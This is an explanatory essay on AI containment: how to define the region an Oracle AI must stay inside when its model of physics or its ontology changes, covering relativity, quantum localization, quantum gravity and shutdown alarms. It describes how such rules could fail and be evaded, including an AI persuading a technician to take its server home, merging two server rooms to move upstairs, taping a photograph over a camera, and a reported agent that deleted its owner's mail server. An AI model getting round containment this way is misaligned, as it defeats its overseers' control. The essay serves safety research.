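# Defining a region an AI must stay inside when its model of physics may change

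## What it means to tell an AI to stay inside a region

AI containment is the area of AI safety research on keeping an AI system from acting outside a limited part of the world. The usual candidate is an Oracle AI, which is meant to act on the world only by answering questions. Its builders can lock it in a room, and they can also give it a rule to stay there. Such a rule needs a definition of the containment region, the part of the world the AI must stay inside.

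The builders have to define the region in terms the AI uses, which come from its current model of the world. A capable AI will revise that model. It may replace its physics, or just find a way to represent a building that takes less computation, and the old definition can then refer to a different place, or to none. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) raised this problem in a short passage on spatial restrictions. Few people have written about it directly since, and most of the useful work is on related questions, such as how an AI can keep its goals when its concepts change.

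### World models, ontologies and frames

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a world model, at its core, as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An agent can use these predictions to compare actions before taking any of them. The survey also criticizes researchers' use of the term to mean quite different things. The narrow sense of next-state prediction is enough for containment, because an AI that obeys a spatial rule has to check, for each action it considers, whether it would still be inside the region in the predicted state.

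An ontology is the set of things, states and relations that make up a world model. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a master's thesis in philosophy, distinguishes this computer science sense of the word, the way a particular system represents things, from the older philosophical sense, the study of what there is. Only the computer science sense matters here. An ontology in this sense can change suddenly even if the world does not, as when an AI replaces particles with fields in its model of physics.

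Coordinates need a reference frame, which is the set of objects and conventions that determine which places the numbers refer to. To use "latitude 51.75 north", for example, people must first agree on an equator, a shape for the earth and a set of survey stations that tie the numbers to the ground.

Specifying a region means stating it in terms the AI uses, while enforcing it means keeping the AI inside by walls, locks and other outside means. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, classifies physical measures such as a Faraday cage or a concrete bunker as "capability control", and rules for the AI to follow as "motivational control". It treats the physical measures as well understood and prefers crude precautions to clever ones, because an AI might hack an elaborate lock but cannot kick down a wall without limbs. Walls don't stop the AI from persuading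 a technician who trusts it to open the door, however, and the companion paper predicts that most further gains will come from motivational control. Bostrom still had hopes for this approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), he proposes motivating a system to confine itself to a small scale and a narrow context.

A perfect definition of the region is no use if the AI has no motive to respect it. But even if the AI sincerely tries to stay inside, it is still unclear what exactly it is trying to do.

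### The 2012 passage

The passage on spatial restrictions sets three requirements. The AI must understand its own location and the effects of its actions. Someone must then define the box for it, either by pointing, as in "this lead box right here", or by giving coordinates. None of the AI's actions may change that definition.

An AI must understand more than it might seem to follow a rule about staying inside a region. According to the companion paper, it needs to understand its own existence, its physical location, how causality works and its own position in the causal network, and its builders need it to understand the ontology in the same way they do. Present-day agents still struggle with this. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its own mail server to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It had milder options, and it failed to see that its owner would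 lose the use of the server too. One incident with one agent is weak evidence of what the best systems can do, but this kind of mistake would make a spatial rule worthless.

Defining the box is also difficult because the words of the definition have to refer to something in the AI's model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a method for recovering an environment's dynamics from a competent agent's policy, meaning how it chooses actions to pursue many different goals, so this kind of competence implies a world model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, adds that the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. If the agent can handle goals that chain $n$ sub-goals, the error in each transition probability is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the theorem does not establish how the agent represents the model internally,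 or whether it does so at all. An AI could correctly predict what happens when somebody opens the door of a room, and its builders might still be unable to find a variable that represents the room.

Some systems make the search easier. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a program for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The program extracts from its observations an explicit list of objects with their types, properties and relations, and a builder could in principle read that list and write a rule in terms of it. However, the program draws up the list itself and prioritizes errors in it when exploring, so the rule would depend on something under constant revision.

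The companion paper divides "stay in the box" into parts that must each be defined. The builders must define "the OAI" (the Oracle AI) to include its copies and near-copies, as the 2012 text also requires. The companion paper calls defining "the box" easier and defining "staying in" it harder, because the definition must allow waste heat from the computer to reach the outside world but forbid a laser that the AI builds to blast the outside. This ranking assumes that the builders have already defined space and time, which the same paper calls the biggest challenge of all. According to the paper, the builders must also rule out the possibility that the AI discovers a new theory of physics, realises that electrons or wave functions do not exist, and concludes that "all its restrictions are meaningless".

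The definition should cover time as well as space. An order to stay inside until midnight does not restrain an AI that can change what it counts as midnight, so the companion paper treats an AI that can redefine its own chronology as a security risk.

Write-protecting the file that contains the rule only partly meets the demand that no action may alter the definition, because the AI can still change what the text refers to. For example, if the region is defined as the inside of a particular lead box, the AI can move the region by moving the box. The 2012 paper also sketches some remedies, including shutting the AI down when its ontology changes, defining the boundary by the signals that cross it, and training the AI to keep to the boundary without a written definition.

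### A server in a locked room

Suppose an Oracle AI runs on a single server, in a rack, in a locked room on the ground floor of an office building. Its builders want it to stay inside, and they consider three wordings:

- Coordinates. The region is the block of space between two latitudes, two longitudes and two heights, which the builders measured along the walls, floor and ceiling.
- The hardware. The region is this server: the steel case with this serial number, and everything in it.
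- The room. The region is the room behind this door.

On the day of installation, the coordinates and the room pick out the same volume, and the hardware is a smaller volume within it, so an AI that stays in the server satisfies all three definitions. If movers take the server to another building, the AI is still inside the region by the hardware definition but outside it by the other two. If the owners knock through a wall, the room has either doubled in size or ceased to exist, while the block of coordinates stays the same. Even if nobody touches anything, the continent drifts a few centimetres a year against a global grid, so the coordinates slowly stop matching the room. The right definition depends on what the builders wanted, which they did not have to decide on the first day.

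### Four ways for the definition to fail

The example is enough to separate four failures that discussions of the subject easily run together.

1. The definition refers to nothing. The builders defined the server as a list of the atoms in it, and the AI now uses a physics without atoms.
2. The definition fits several regions equally well. The AI learns that the room has a false ceiling with a crawl space above it, and "the room" could end at the tiles or at the concrete.
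3. The definition refers to the wrong region. A software update switches the AI to another geodetic datum (the convention that ties latitude and longitude to the ground), and the same numbers now mark out a piece of the car park a hundred metres away.
4. The definition refers correctly, but the AI can move what it refers to. The AI talks a technician into taking the server home, and the region "this server" goes along.

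A definition can refer to nothing even without a scientific revolution, if whoever wrote it made a false assumption. Pärnpuu discusses what he calls warrantless goals, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. An AI told to stay in "the basement server room" of a building without a basement has the same problem.

The article *Ontology identification* describes a close parallel to the false ceiling. An imaginary AI turns as much matter as it can into diamond, which its builders define in terms of carbon atoms. The AI then learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The old definition doesn't answer this question because the question couldn't be expressed in the old ontology. Further measurement won't answer it either, because the answer depends on what the builders wanted.

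The same failure can occur at a deeper level, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures, a point *Natural Latents* (2025) credits to the philosopher Quine. *Math for AI safety* asks mathematicians whether such models must nevertheless be translatable into one another, and under what conditions. Until someone can show that the conditions hold for a given AI, we can't conclude from its good predictions about the server room that it has a concept with the same boundaries as the builders' concept of the room.

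A definition that refers to the wrong region is probably the worst of the four, because nothing appears to be wrong. The AI checks the coordinates, gets a definite yes and carries on. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong drew up a typology, which Pärnpuu reproduces, of what a change of ontology may do to an AI's goals. Armstrong sees no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, and low danger if its goals are too scrambled for it to act on. If it can still act on the scrambled goals, he rates the danger very high, though people may be able to detect the change. He rates the danger "maximal" only when a lot of noise is added to the goals, because people would find that change difficult to detect. These are one researcher's judgements about goals in general, and no experiment supports them. But the same reasoning applies to regions, because people have little cause to intervene when an AI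 reports that it is still inside the region and is correct according to its own definition.

A separate problem is that an AI could move the thing the definition refers to, even if its model of physics were complete and it understood "this server" perfectly. The 2012 requirement that no action alter the definition is the safeguard against this.

### Ontological crises, and which AIs have them

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent undergoes an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well-defined in the new one. The agent cannot plan towards the goal until it resolves the crisis. His example is an agent taught classical physics that has to maintain a temperature "within a given region of space". The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and a quantum ontology may contain no atoms. De Blanc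 discusses this problem for temperature but not for the region. For containment, the region matters most, and the agent's concept of it comes from the same classical physics as its concept of atoms.

He treats a goal as a function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ that gives a number to every state of the old ontology $O_0$. He did not write about containment, but a containment rule fits the same mould: it is a function $r: O_0 \to \{0,1\}$, with 1 for "inside". To vet an action $a$ in a state $s$, the AI adds up the probabilities of all the inside states that might follow:

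$$P(\text{inside} \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in O_0} P_0(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s').$$

After the change, the AI makes predictions about the states of a new ontology $O_1$, and $r$ is not defined for any of them. The probability of being inside the region is then undefined, because there are no values of $r$ to add up. The program will still do something, depending on a default that its builders may never have thought about.

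*Ontology identification* describes the odd effects of one such default on the diamond-maker. Suppose its designers let it consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it will conclude that it lives in a classical universe where a giant computer simulates quantum physics for its benefit, and it will try to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe. An agent that is indifferent to every universe made of quarks behaves the same way as one that assigns those universes zero probability.

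The same reasoning applies to the server if the builders wrote the rule as a penalty for being outside the region, and the AI has come to give the old ontology a probability of one in a thousand. If the old ontology is wrong, the penalty is the same whatever the AI does, so it gives the AI no reason to avoid any action. The penalty therefore has only a thousandth of the influence the builders intended. The reward for a good answer keeps its full weight because the AI can recognise a good answer under either ontology.

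The problem may have a more likely trigger than new physics. The same article expects it to arise much earlier, when an AI finds a more efficient way to represent something familiar. A realistic AI would not model a building atom by atom. The AI in the locked room might start from a floor plan and later find that a network of cables, power circuits and doors predicts events in the building better and with less computation. Its model would then no longer include "the room", even though its physics had not changed.

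This problem affects only an AI that consults the definition when it chooses what to do. A chess program on the same server also stays in the room, but its confinement doesn't depend on any representation of the room, so changing how it represents chess positions couldn't affect whether it stays there. Pärnpuu names two conditions for the problem to arise, a strong capacity to learn and a good deal of autonomy. In 2016 he wrote that it was not yet a practical problem, because programmers designed or supervised their systems' representations by hand. *OPINE-World* is a sign that this has begun to change, though only in small puzzle-game worlds.

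De Blanc mentions one kind of powerful learner that avoids the problem of a changing ontology. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, pursues only a reward signal among its inputs, and the set of possible input sequences stays the same however its ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people care about, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. The equivalent for the server would be a rule that the camera must show the machine in its rack. That rule would still apply after any change in the agent's physics, but it could be satisfied by taping a photograph over the lens.

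## What relativity and quantum theory do to the idea of a region

A new theory of physics can make the definition of the server room refer to a region whose boundary is off by some distance, or to nothing at all. From Newton to quantum gravity, the error in distance has generally shrunk while the definition has lost more of its meaning. For a room 10 metres long, the oldest theory allows by far the largest error. The newest theories remove the most meaning, even though they shift the walls by amounts that no instrument could detect.

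### Newton and the moving Earth

Suppose the builders define the region in coordinates centred on the Sun, which suit planetary orbits. At installation, they measure the positions of the walls and record them as three pairs of numbers. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so the room moves its own length in a third of a millisecond and is then outside the volume those numbers define. If the builders instead put the origin at the centre of the Earth but keep the axes pointing at the same stars, the room still leaves the volume after 35 milliseconds, because the ground at 51.75 degrees north moves east at about 290 metres a second.

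"The same place" has lost its meaning when applied to two different times. In Newton's mechanics, two laboratories that move past each other at constant velocity obey the same laws, so no mechanical experiment can single out one of them as being at rest. Newton still believed in absolute space. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999) recounts, Leibniz taunted Newton's spokesman Clarke by asking how the world would change if East and West were switched. A believer in absolute space has to answer that every body would be somewhere else, even though the distances between bodies would be unchanged. Likewise, nobody could ever check whether the server was inside a region defined in absolute space.

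The builders can solve this by naming a reference frame, here one that turns with the Earth, which makes the Newtonian definition exact. If they name the wrong frame, the error grows by 30 kilometres every second, but the definition still specifies one precise volume at each moment. A revision of surveying coordinates causes a far smaller error of the same kind.

### Special relativity and "the region now"

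A rule that the AI must be inside the region at every moment assumes that "this moment" means the same thing at both ends of the room. Einstein's special theory of relativity removes that assumption. Put a lamp in the middle of the room and switch it on. For someone standing in the room, the flash reaches both end walls at the same time. Now let an observer at rest relative to the Sun watch the room go by lengthwise at speed $v$. Light has the same speed $c$ for this observer too, but the rear wall moves towards the flash and the front wall moves away from it. The flash therefore reaches the rear wall first, and the delay before it reaches the front wall is

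$$\Delta t = \frac{L/2}{c-v} - \frac{L/2}{c+v} = \frac{vL}{c^2-v^2} \approx \frac{vL}{c^2}.$$

For $L = 10$ metres and $v = 30$ kilometres a second this comes to about 3 picoseconds, or 3 million-millionths of a second. A 3-gigahertz processor takes a hundred times as long over a single clock cycle. The same observer also finds the room shorter than its occupants do, with a length of

$$L' = L\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2} \approx L\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{2c^2}\right),$$

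which takes off about 50 nanometres, roughly half the width of a flu virus.

Neither effect could help an AI leave the region. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only when not even light could travel from one to the other, so neither event can influence the other. But the disagreement grows with distance. If the region consisted of two server rooms, one on Earth and one on Mars, 225 million kilometres apart, the same formula would give a disagreement of 75 milliseconds. A rule that only one room may run the AI at any given moment would be ambiguous by that much, which is long enough for software to do a good deal.

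Physicists avoid the problem by using events, meaning places at an instant, instead of places. Every point of the walls traces a line through spacetime, and together these lines enclose a tube. Observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which events in the tube are simultaneous, but they agree about which events it contains. "Stay in the room" becomes "act only at events inside the tube". A deadline ends the tube, and the builders have to say which clock determines it. Because of its motion alone, a clock on the server-room wall falls about 0.16 seconds a year behind one at rest relative to the Sun.

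The tube covers the same room as before, so the builders lose nothing in practice, but it is a new mathematical object. The function $r$, adapted from de Blanc, applies to the state of the world at a moment, and in relativity different observers divide the world into different moments. Somebody has to rewrite $r$ so that it applies to events, though physicists find this so easy that they hardly notice doing it.

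### General relativity and the hole argument

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes it impossible for the builders to list the events of the tube directly, without mentioning walls. The theory starts from a manifold, a set of events that one can label smoothly with four numbers. The labels have no physical meaning, and which event is labelled zero depends on who did the labelling. Distances and durations come from a separate object, the metric field, which also represents gravity. Newton's theory and special relativity also allow arbitrary labels, but their geometry is the same whatever matter is present, whereas in general relativity it depends on the matter.

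Physicists can observe only the quantities that stay the same under every relabelling, such as the length of a cable or the time that passes on the server's own clock. The hole argument shows how little is left of an event apart from these quantities. In this example, the hole is everything inside an imaginary boundary around the server room for one hour. In one solution of Einstein's equations, the server passes through a certain event $E$ in the hole. Sliding the metric and all the matter smoothly across the events inside the hole, while leaving everything outside untouched, gives another solution in which the server misses $E$. The result is still a solution because the sliding preserves every relation in which the laws are stated. The server is just as far from the door as before, its clock has ticked just as often, and any message it sent has reached the same technician.

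Someone who thinks that events exist independently of what happens at them has to say that these are two different worlds. No observation could distinguish them, and the laws don't determine which one is actual, even given a complete description of everything outside the hole. In 1987 Earman and Norton used this to argue against substantivalism, the view that spacetime is a thing in its own right. They concluded, as Pooley (2020) puts it, that substantivalism would make general relativity indeterministic in a radical and problematic way. The usual response is to accept that the two solutions describe the same world.

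Einstein had invented the argument late in 1913 for a different purpose. He had failed to find a satisfactory theory that allowed arbitrary coordinates, and he used the hole to argue that no such theory could be acceptable. He returned to arbitrary coordinates in 1915 and explained in 1916 where the argument went wrong. He now held that the physical content of a theory consists entirely of coincidences, such as two particles meeting, and sliding the fields around preserves all of these.

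A list of bare events is therefore useless as a containment region. Whether the server is at $E$ makes no difference to anything the AI could measure, so the AI could never tell whether it was obeying the rule. The builders have to identify the tube's events by the matter and fields there, for instance as the events that the walls enclose. Philosophers still disagree about what this implies for the nature of spacetime, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many responses. Some count the metric as part of spacetime. Maudlin holds that an event's distances to other events are essential to it, so an event with different distances would be a different event. Weatherall thinks that mathematicians already treat the two solutions as a single structure, so no puzzle arises. This disagreement doesn't matter for containment, because none of these positions offers a way to find a bare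 event by observation.

The debate's more important result for an AI that revises its own model is that two structures can be different even if a transformation turns one perfectly into the other. The encyclopedia article gives the example of parallel planes in ordinary space, which are different planes even though any one can be slid onto any other. Likewise, an office building may have two identical server rooms, one above the other. An AI that looks for symmetries to simplify its model could merge them into one "server room" and no longer be able to tell whether it had left the one it must stay in. Only physical considerations, which the model's mathematics doesn't contain, can settle whether a difference is surplus description.

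The practical corrections are again minute. A clock at the ceiling of a 3-metre room gains about 10 nanoseconds a year on one at the floor. Relativity also conflicts slightly with the 2012 requirement that no action of the AI may change the definition. A region defined as everything within 5 metres of a certain bolt depends on the metric, which the AI alters whenever it has anything moved. Moving a 30-kilogram server changes distances a metre away by a few parts in $10^{26}$. Read strictly, the requirement is therefore impossible to meet. Nobody would read it that way, but a formal version must define what counts as no change.

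### Quantum theory and the whereabouts of a particle

So far, the region has been in doubt, but the server has had a definite location. In quantum theory, a particle generally has only probabilities of being found in various places. The builders could accept that if, in at least some states, the particle were certain to be found inside the room. From the 1970s onwards, physicists proved that adding relativity rules out such states. *The localization problem* (2025), a review of these theorems, calls Gerhard Hegerfeldt's 1974 theorem the most significant result of that period.

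Halvorson and Clifton set out Hegerfeldt's reasoning in *No place for particles in relativistic quantum theories?* He assumes that energy has a lowest possible value, since otherwise one could draw unlimited energy out of a single particle. From this he derives the lemma that the probability of finding the particle outside a given region is either zero at all times or above zero at almost all times, so it can't be zero for a while and then rise. Suppose an electron is certainly in the server room at noon. If nothing travels faster than light, it will certainly still be within a slightly larger region for a short time afterwards. During that time the probability of finding it outside the larger region is zero, so by the lemma it is zero at all times. This holds however slightly the larger region extends beyond the room, so the electron can never leave the room. Since electrons do leave rooms,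 one has to give up either the speed limit or the idea that the electron was ever certainly inside.

David Malament reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from a weaker assumption about causes. He required only that a measurement in one region not affect the statistics of measurements in another region too far away for light to reach in time. He also assumed that a particle cannot be found in two separate places at once, that the theory treats all places and times alike, and that energy has a lowest value. Together, these four conditions imply that the probability of finding the particle in any bounded region is zero in every state. This result is absurd for a theory of particles, so no such theory can satisfy all four.

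Paul Busch found that a particle can't be in any bounded region with certainty, even if positions are allowed to be fuzzy. Halvorson and Clifton showed that, under mild conditions, the probability of finding it there must be zero even with fuzzy positions. They also proved that in quantum field theory, which takes fields as basic and treats particles as excitations of them, no exact quantity can represent "the number of particles in this room", at least for fields that do not interact.

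The Reeh–Schlieder theorem, an older result about quantum fields, implies that any device that lies wholly within a bounded region and can click at all has some probability of clicking in a perfect vacuum. It also implies that a suitable operation inside the room, applied to the vacuum, can produce a state arbitrarily close to any state of the field, including one with a new object on the Moon. This does not let the AI affect the Moon, because the operation amounts to making a measurement and keeping only the cases with a particular, usually very improbable, result. The operation relies on correlations that the vacuum already contains, and the average over all the results shows no change in anything that could be measured on the Moon.

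These theorems undermine the idea of a particle, and with it any definition that lists the server's particles and checks whether each one is inside the region. They leave the idea of a region intact. Quantum field theory assigns to every region of spacetime a set of quantities that can be measured there, and measurements in two regions don't disturb each other if light can't travel between them.

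Some philosophers dispute what the theorems imply. Barrett argues that nobody can judge Malament's assumptions until physicists solve the measurement problem, the question of how a quantum measurement produces a single definite result. If the solution changes how quantum states evolve, one of the assumptions may be false. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) makes the related objection that Malament's framework inherits the interpretive problems of ordinary quantum mechanics. Halvorson and Clifton answer that nobody has a working model that keeps localised particles by changing how states evolve and still reproduces the interference effects seen in experiments. These objections may be right about the world, but an AI that adopts the standard theory as its world model will still face the problem the theorems raise.

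Halvorson and Clifton also explain why the rest of us never do. Let $R(O)$ be the quantities that one can measure within a region $O$, and let

$$R_\delta(O) = \{\, C : \|C - C'\| < \delta \text{ for some } C' \in R(O) \,\}$$

be those that differ from a local quantity by less than $\delta$, in the sense that their average results never differ by more than that. However small $\delta$ is, this second set contains detectors that stay perfectly silent in a vacuum. Real instruments have errors much larger than any $\delta$ that matters, so an experimenter can't tell such a detector from a strictly local one, and everything looks as if particles had places. For an electron the blur fades over about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ metres, a few hundred times less than the width of an atom.

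A containment rule needs a tolerance to use this. If the rule "every particle of the server must be inside" requires certainty, it counts the AI as outside whatever the AI does, so it can't guide the AI's behavior. The builders would instead have to require that suitable detectors outside the room respond with a probability below some $\varepsilon$, whose value physics does not supply.

### Gravity and quantum theory together

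No accepted theory combines quantum theory with gravity, but Giddings, Marolf and Hartle conclude in *Observables in effective gravity* that local fields are not observables once gravity is present. The temperature at a point $x$, for example, depends on which event is labeled $x$, and in general relativity the labels have no physical meaning. A quantity that is both local in this sense and independent of the labels would have to be the same everywhere.

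Torre, in *Gravitational Observables and Local Symmetries*, proved a sharper result for a universe that contains only gravity and is closed, meaning finite and without an edge. He showed that only trivial observables can be built by adding up, over all of space, some function of the gravitational field and its rate of change at each point. Any such observable would correspond to a local symmetry of Einstein's equations, and the only such symmetries are relabelling and an overall change of scale, neither of which yields anything new. The result is sometimes overstated. It applies only to quantities that stay constant in time, as *The issue of time in generally covariant theories and the Komar-Bergmann approach* points out, and it assumes a universe without matter, whereas any universe with server rooms contains matter.

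Physicists replace local quantities with relational ones. In the notation of *Quantum gravity observables* (Giddings, 2025), they choose one reference quantity $X^A$ for each spacetime dimension and evaluate a quantity $O$ at the point where each $X^A$ has a chosen value $y^A$. In a server room, the reference quantities could be the readings of a clock and three laser rangefinders. This method works only where the readings pick out a single point. *Local and gauge invariant observables in gravity* (Khavkine, 2015) finds enough generalised local observables to distinguish all the geometries in a broad class, but each may be undefined for some geometries, and two of them may be defined for different sets of geometries. A containment rule's definition of a region can therefore work perfectly in the actual world but be undefined in another world that the AI has to consider when it plans.

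Relational quantities may also fail to stay in their own region. Matter always comes with a gravitational field, and nothing screens gravity. Donnelly and Giddings (2015), in *Diffeomorphism-invariant observables and their nonlocal algebra*, constructed the operators that create a particle together with its field, as far as the first order in Newton's constant $G$. They found that operators belonging to separate regions no longer commute, which is the mathematical sign that measurements in one region can affect those in another. The size of the effect for a mass $m$ at a distance $d$ is about

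$$\frac{Gm}{c^2 d}.$$

For a 30-kilogram server and a distance of 10 metres, this is about $2 \times 10^{-27}$. Giddings adds that the field outside carries little information because, to the same order, it depends on the matter inside only through its total energy, momentum and angular momentum. An outside observer could in principle use the server's gravity to measure its mass, but not to read its memory. Giddings does not expect this separation to remain exact in a complete theory.

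Goeller, Höhn and Kirklin (2022) argue in *Diffeomorphism-invariant observables and dynamical frames in gravity* that relational observables can respect locality, the ban on influences between separate regions. In their view, Donnelly and Giddings found otherwise because they assumed a boundary at infinity and required their observables to be unaffected only by an approximate form of relabelling. The disagreement is about which observables to use, and no experiment is close to settling it.

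Holography would change the definition of a region more than anything discussed so far. In the best-understood example, a theory with gravity in a certain kind of curved space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the boundary of that space, which has one dimension fewer. Giddings argues briefly that gravity should allow something like this because operators defined at infinity can shift a quantity from deep inside space out towards the boundary, though he notes that important parts of the argument are missing. The curved space in the example is also unlike our universe, for which physicists have no equally well-established description of this kind.

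Suppose an AI found a description of our world with only two dimensions of space, and adopted it because it made some calculations easier. The new description would still contain all the information about the server, but spread over the boundary in a complicated pattern, with no volume that anyone could identify as the room. The builders' definition uses three dimensions of space, so it couldn't be applied, even though the two descriptions make identical predictions and the practical error is zero. By contrast, the definition was still clear in Sun-centred coordinates, although it was off by 30 kilometres after a second.

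### The old region as an approximation

A good reply to these difficulties is that physicists accept a new theory only if it reproduces the successes of the old one, which include its description of rooms. Special relativity reproduces Newton's description of a room to within 50 nanometres, and quantum field theory explains why a server seems to have a definite location. Giddings, Marolf and Hartle call extreme the view that nobody can identify observables even approximately until we have the final theory of quantum gravity. An AI clever enough to discover new physics should be able to recover the room from it, and a discrepancy of 50 nanometres is too small to let the AI escape.

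The reply is right about the physics, and it refutes the idea that a new theory might reveal that there were never any rooms. But in each of these recoveries, a person decided which quantities in the new theory correspond to the old ones, under what conditions they should agree, and how large a difference to ignore. This can be hard even for the best physicists. Einstein had considered essentially the right equations for general relativity before the middle of 1913, but he put them aside because he could not see how they reduced to Newton's theory when gravity is weak. He did not return to them until November 1915.

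A formal definition contains none of these decisions. The function $r$ stays undefined for the new states however closely the two theories' predictions agree, because that agreement is not one of its inputs. A more capable AI would probably find the recovery easier than Einstein did, but it would still need a reason to carry it out when applying the rule, and a standard for deciding which approximate room the builders meant. A model that merges the two identical server rooms can predict each room's temperature, power consumption and network traffic well. If the standard were predictive success, that model would count as a good approximation, and the AI could move upstairs without breaking its rule.

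## Write the region down and shut the AI off when its ontology changes

Builders who can't trust an AI to identify the same region under a new model of physics can leave that job to people. In the 2012 proposal, they define the region in present-day terms and have the AI shut down if it finds itself outside the region or if its ontology changes. People can then study the new model, write a new definition and switch the AI on again.

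The best argument for shutting the AI off is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. An Oracle AI that stops needlessly leaves some questions unanswered for a while, but one that extrapolates the definition wrongly may leave the room. Suppose an escape would be ten thousand times as bad as a day without answers. Stopping for a day is then worthwhile if the change of ontology has more than a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an escape. It is hard to justify a lower estimate for an AI that has just replaced its model of physics.

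Stopping also leaves the choice of a new definition to the people whose wishes determine the right answer. *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis, then describes one its author would not know how to resolve. An AI that kept running through such a crisis would have to guess which definition people would want.

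Colthurst (2013) gives a reason to think that stopping is often unnecessary. Evidence that leads an agent to a new ontology usually also suggests how the old one maps onto it. Special relativity, for example, limits relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also comes with a rule for combining them. Speeds $u$ and $v$ in the same direction, which used to add up to $u+v$, now give

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv/c^2},$$

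which is almost the same at everyday speeds. An AI that stops at that moment has probably just learned most of what it needs to continue. But Colthurst also doubts that carrying the old goals across such a map gives the goals the agent really wants, even when the result is mathematically well-formed. That doubt favours letting people check the result first.

The two conditions for shutdown support each other. If the region is the room and movers load the server into a van, the AI detects that it is outside and shuts down. It can do this only while "outside" has a meaning in its model, so it must also shut down when its ontology changes. Neither condition helps if the region is defined as "this server", because the region then moves with the AI.

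### What the alarm would have to detect

Shutting the AI off when its ontology changes requires a measurable definition of that change. The most literal choice is a change in the state space, the list of variables and values the AI uses to describe the world. An alarm that compares the current list with the original would catch the change from $O_0$ to $O_1$ in de Blanc's account, but it would also go off when the AI merely adds a new kind of badge reader to the list. And it would miss any change in a system whose list is fixed. Most neural networks have a fixed set of units and connections, so whatever they learn about physics goes into the strengths of those connections. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable hypothesis from the start, so quantum theory is among its hypotheses before it makes any observations.

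The builders could instead have the alarm go off when a different hypothesis becomes the most probable. AIXI would trigger this alarm when it moved from classical to quantum physics, but also when it worked out that the cleaners come at six and not at seven. Both are shifts of probability from some programs to others, and nothing in the algorithm marks one of them as special. The alarm would also miss a switch to a cheaper description with the same predictions. By Bayes' rule, data $D$ change the odds between an old hypothesis $H_0$ and a new one $H_1$ like this:

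$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}.$$

If the two hypotheses predict the same data, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds never change. The AI may still switch from one hypothesis to the other to save computing time.

An alarm for failed predictions avoids the need to look inside the model, but predictions can also fail for reasons that don't require a new ontology. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and he again suspected unseen matter. There was none, and general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. The alarm would have gone off for both planets, though only Mercury's orbit required a new ontology, and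 that ontology would have arrived 56 years after the alarm.

Chance alone would also set off the alarm. If the AI makes ten predictions a second and the alarm responds to any event to which the model assigned a probability below one in a million, a perfectly correct model can produce almost one false alarm a day. An alarm that adds up small errors over time does better, but it can't detect a change that leaves the predictions the same, such as the move from a floor plan to a network of cables and doors.

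An alarm based on prediction errors may have no ideal setting. Kummerfeld studies learners for whom the right model may change with the context, and calls a method diligent if, roughly, its errors stay bounded when that happens. A diligent method can't meet the standard statistical requirement of consistency, which is that a method settle on the truth as data accumulate. Intuitively, a learner that settles down has to give each new observation less and less weight, which makes it slow to respond to a change. This result concerns changes in the correct model, not in the AI's vocabulary, but the same tradeoff between reacting quickly and ignoring noise applies to the alarm.

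### AIXI-atomic, an agent whose ontology never changes

Some agents could undergo a scientific revolution without abandoning their ontology. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes one called AIXI-atomic. This detailed version of the diamond-maker can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Each universe it simulates contains one enormously powerful computer on which the agent runs. The agent knows how to use the simulated light that hits its webcam to calculate what data the webcam will send.

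Every hypothesis represents carbon atoms the same way, so one short program can count the diamonds in any of them. A containment rule would work equally well at first. The function $r$ would check whether the server's atoms lie between certain coordinates, and it would have a value in every hypothesis the agent can consider.

Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the best explanation it can express is the giant classical computer that simulates quantum physics. Reaching that conclusion doesn't take much evidence. Suppose that describing the giant computer takes 10,000 extra bits and that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, as in AIXI. If each observation is twice as likely under the new hypothesis as under the old one, the two hypotheses become equally probable after 10,000 observations.

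An alarm on the state space stays silent throughout because everything is still made of atoms. An alarm on predictions may go off during the transition, but afterwards the predictions are excellent. The leading hypothesis changes, but only to another arrangement of the same kinds of things.

Arbital does not discuss containment and says it is not obvious how AIXI-atomic would behave. A containment rule could fail in a worse way than a missed alarm, by allowing every action. Under the new hypothesis, the door and corridor on the webcam are data inside the giant computer, and the agent's server is somewhere outside the simulation. Nothing the agent does to the simulated door moves the server's atoms, so $r$ is 1 after every action, which the rule allows.

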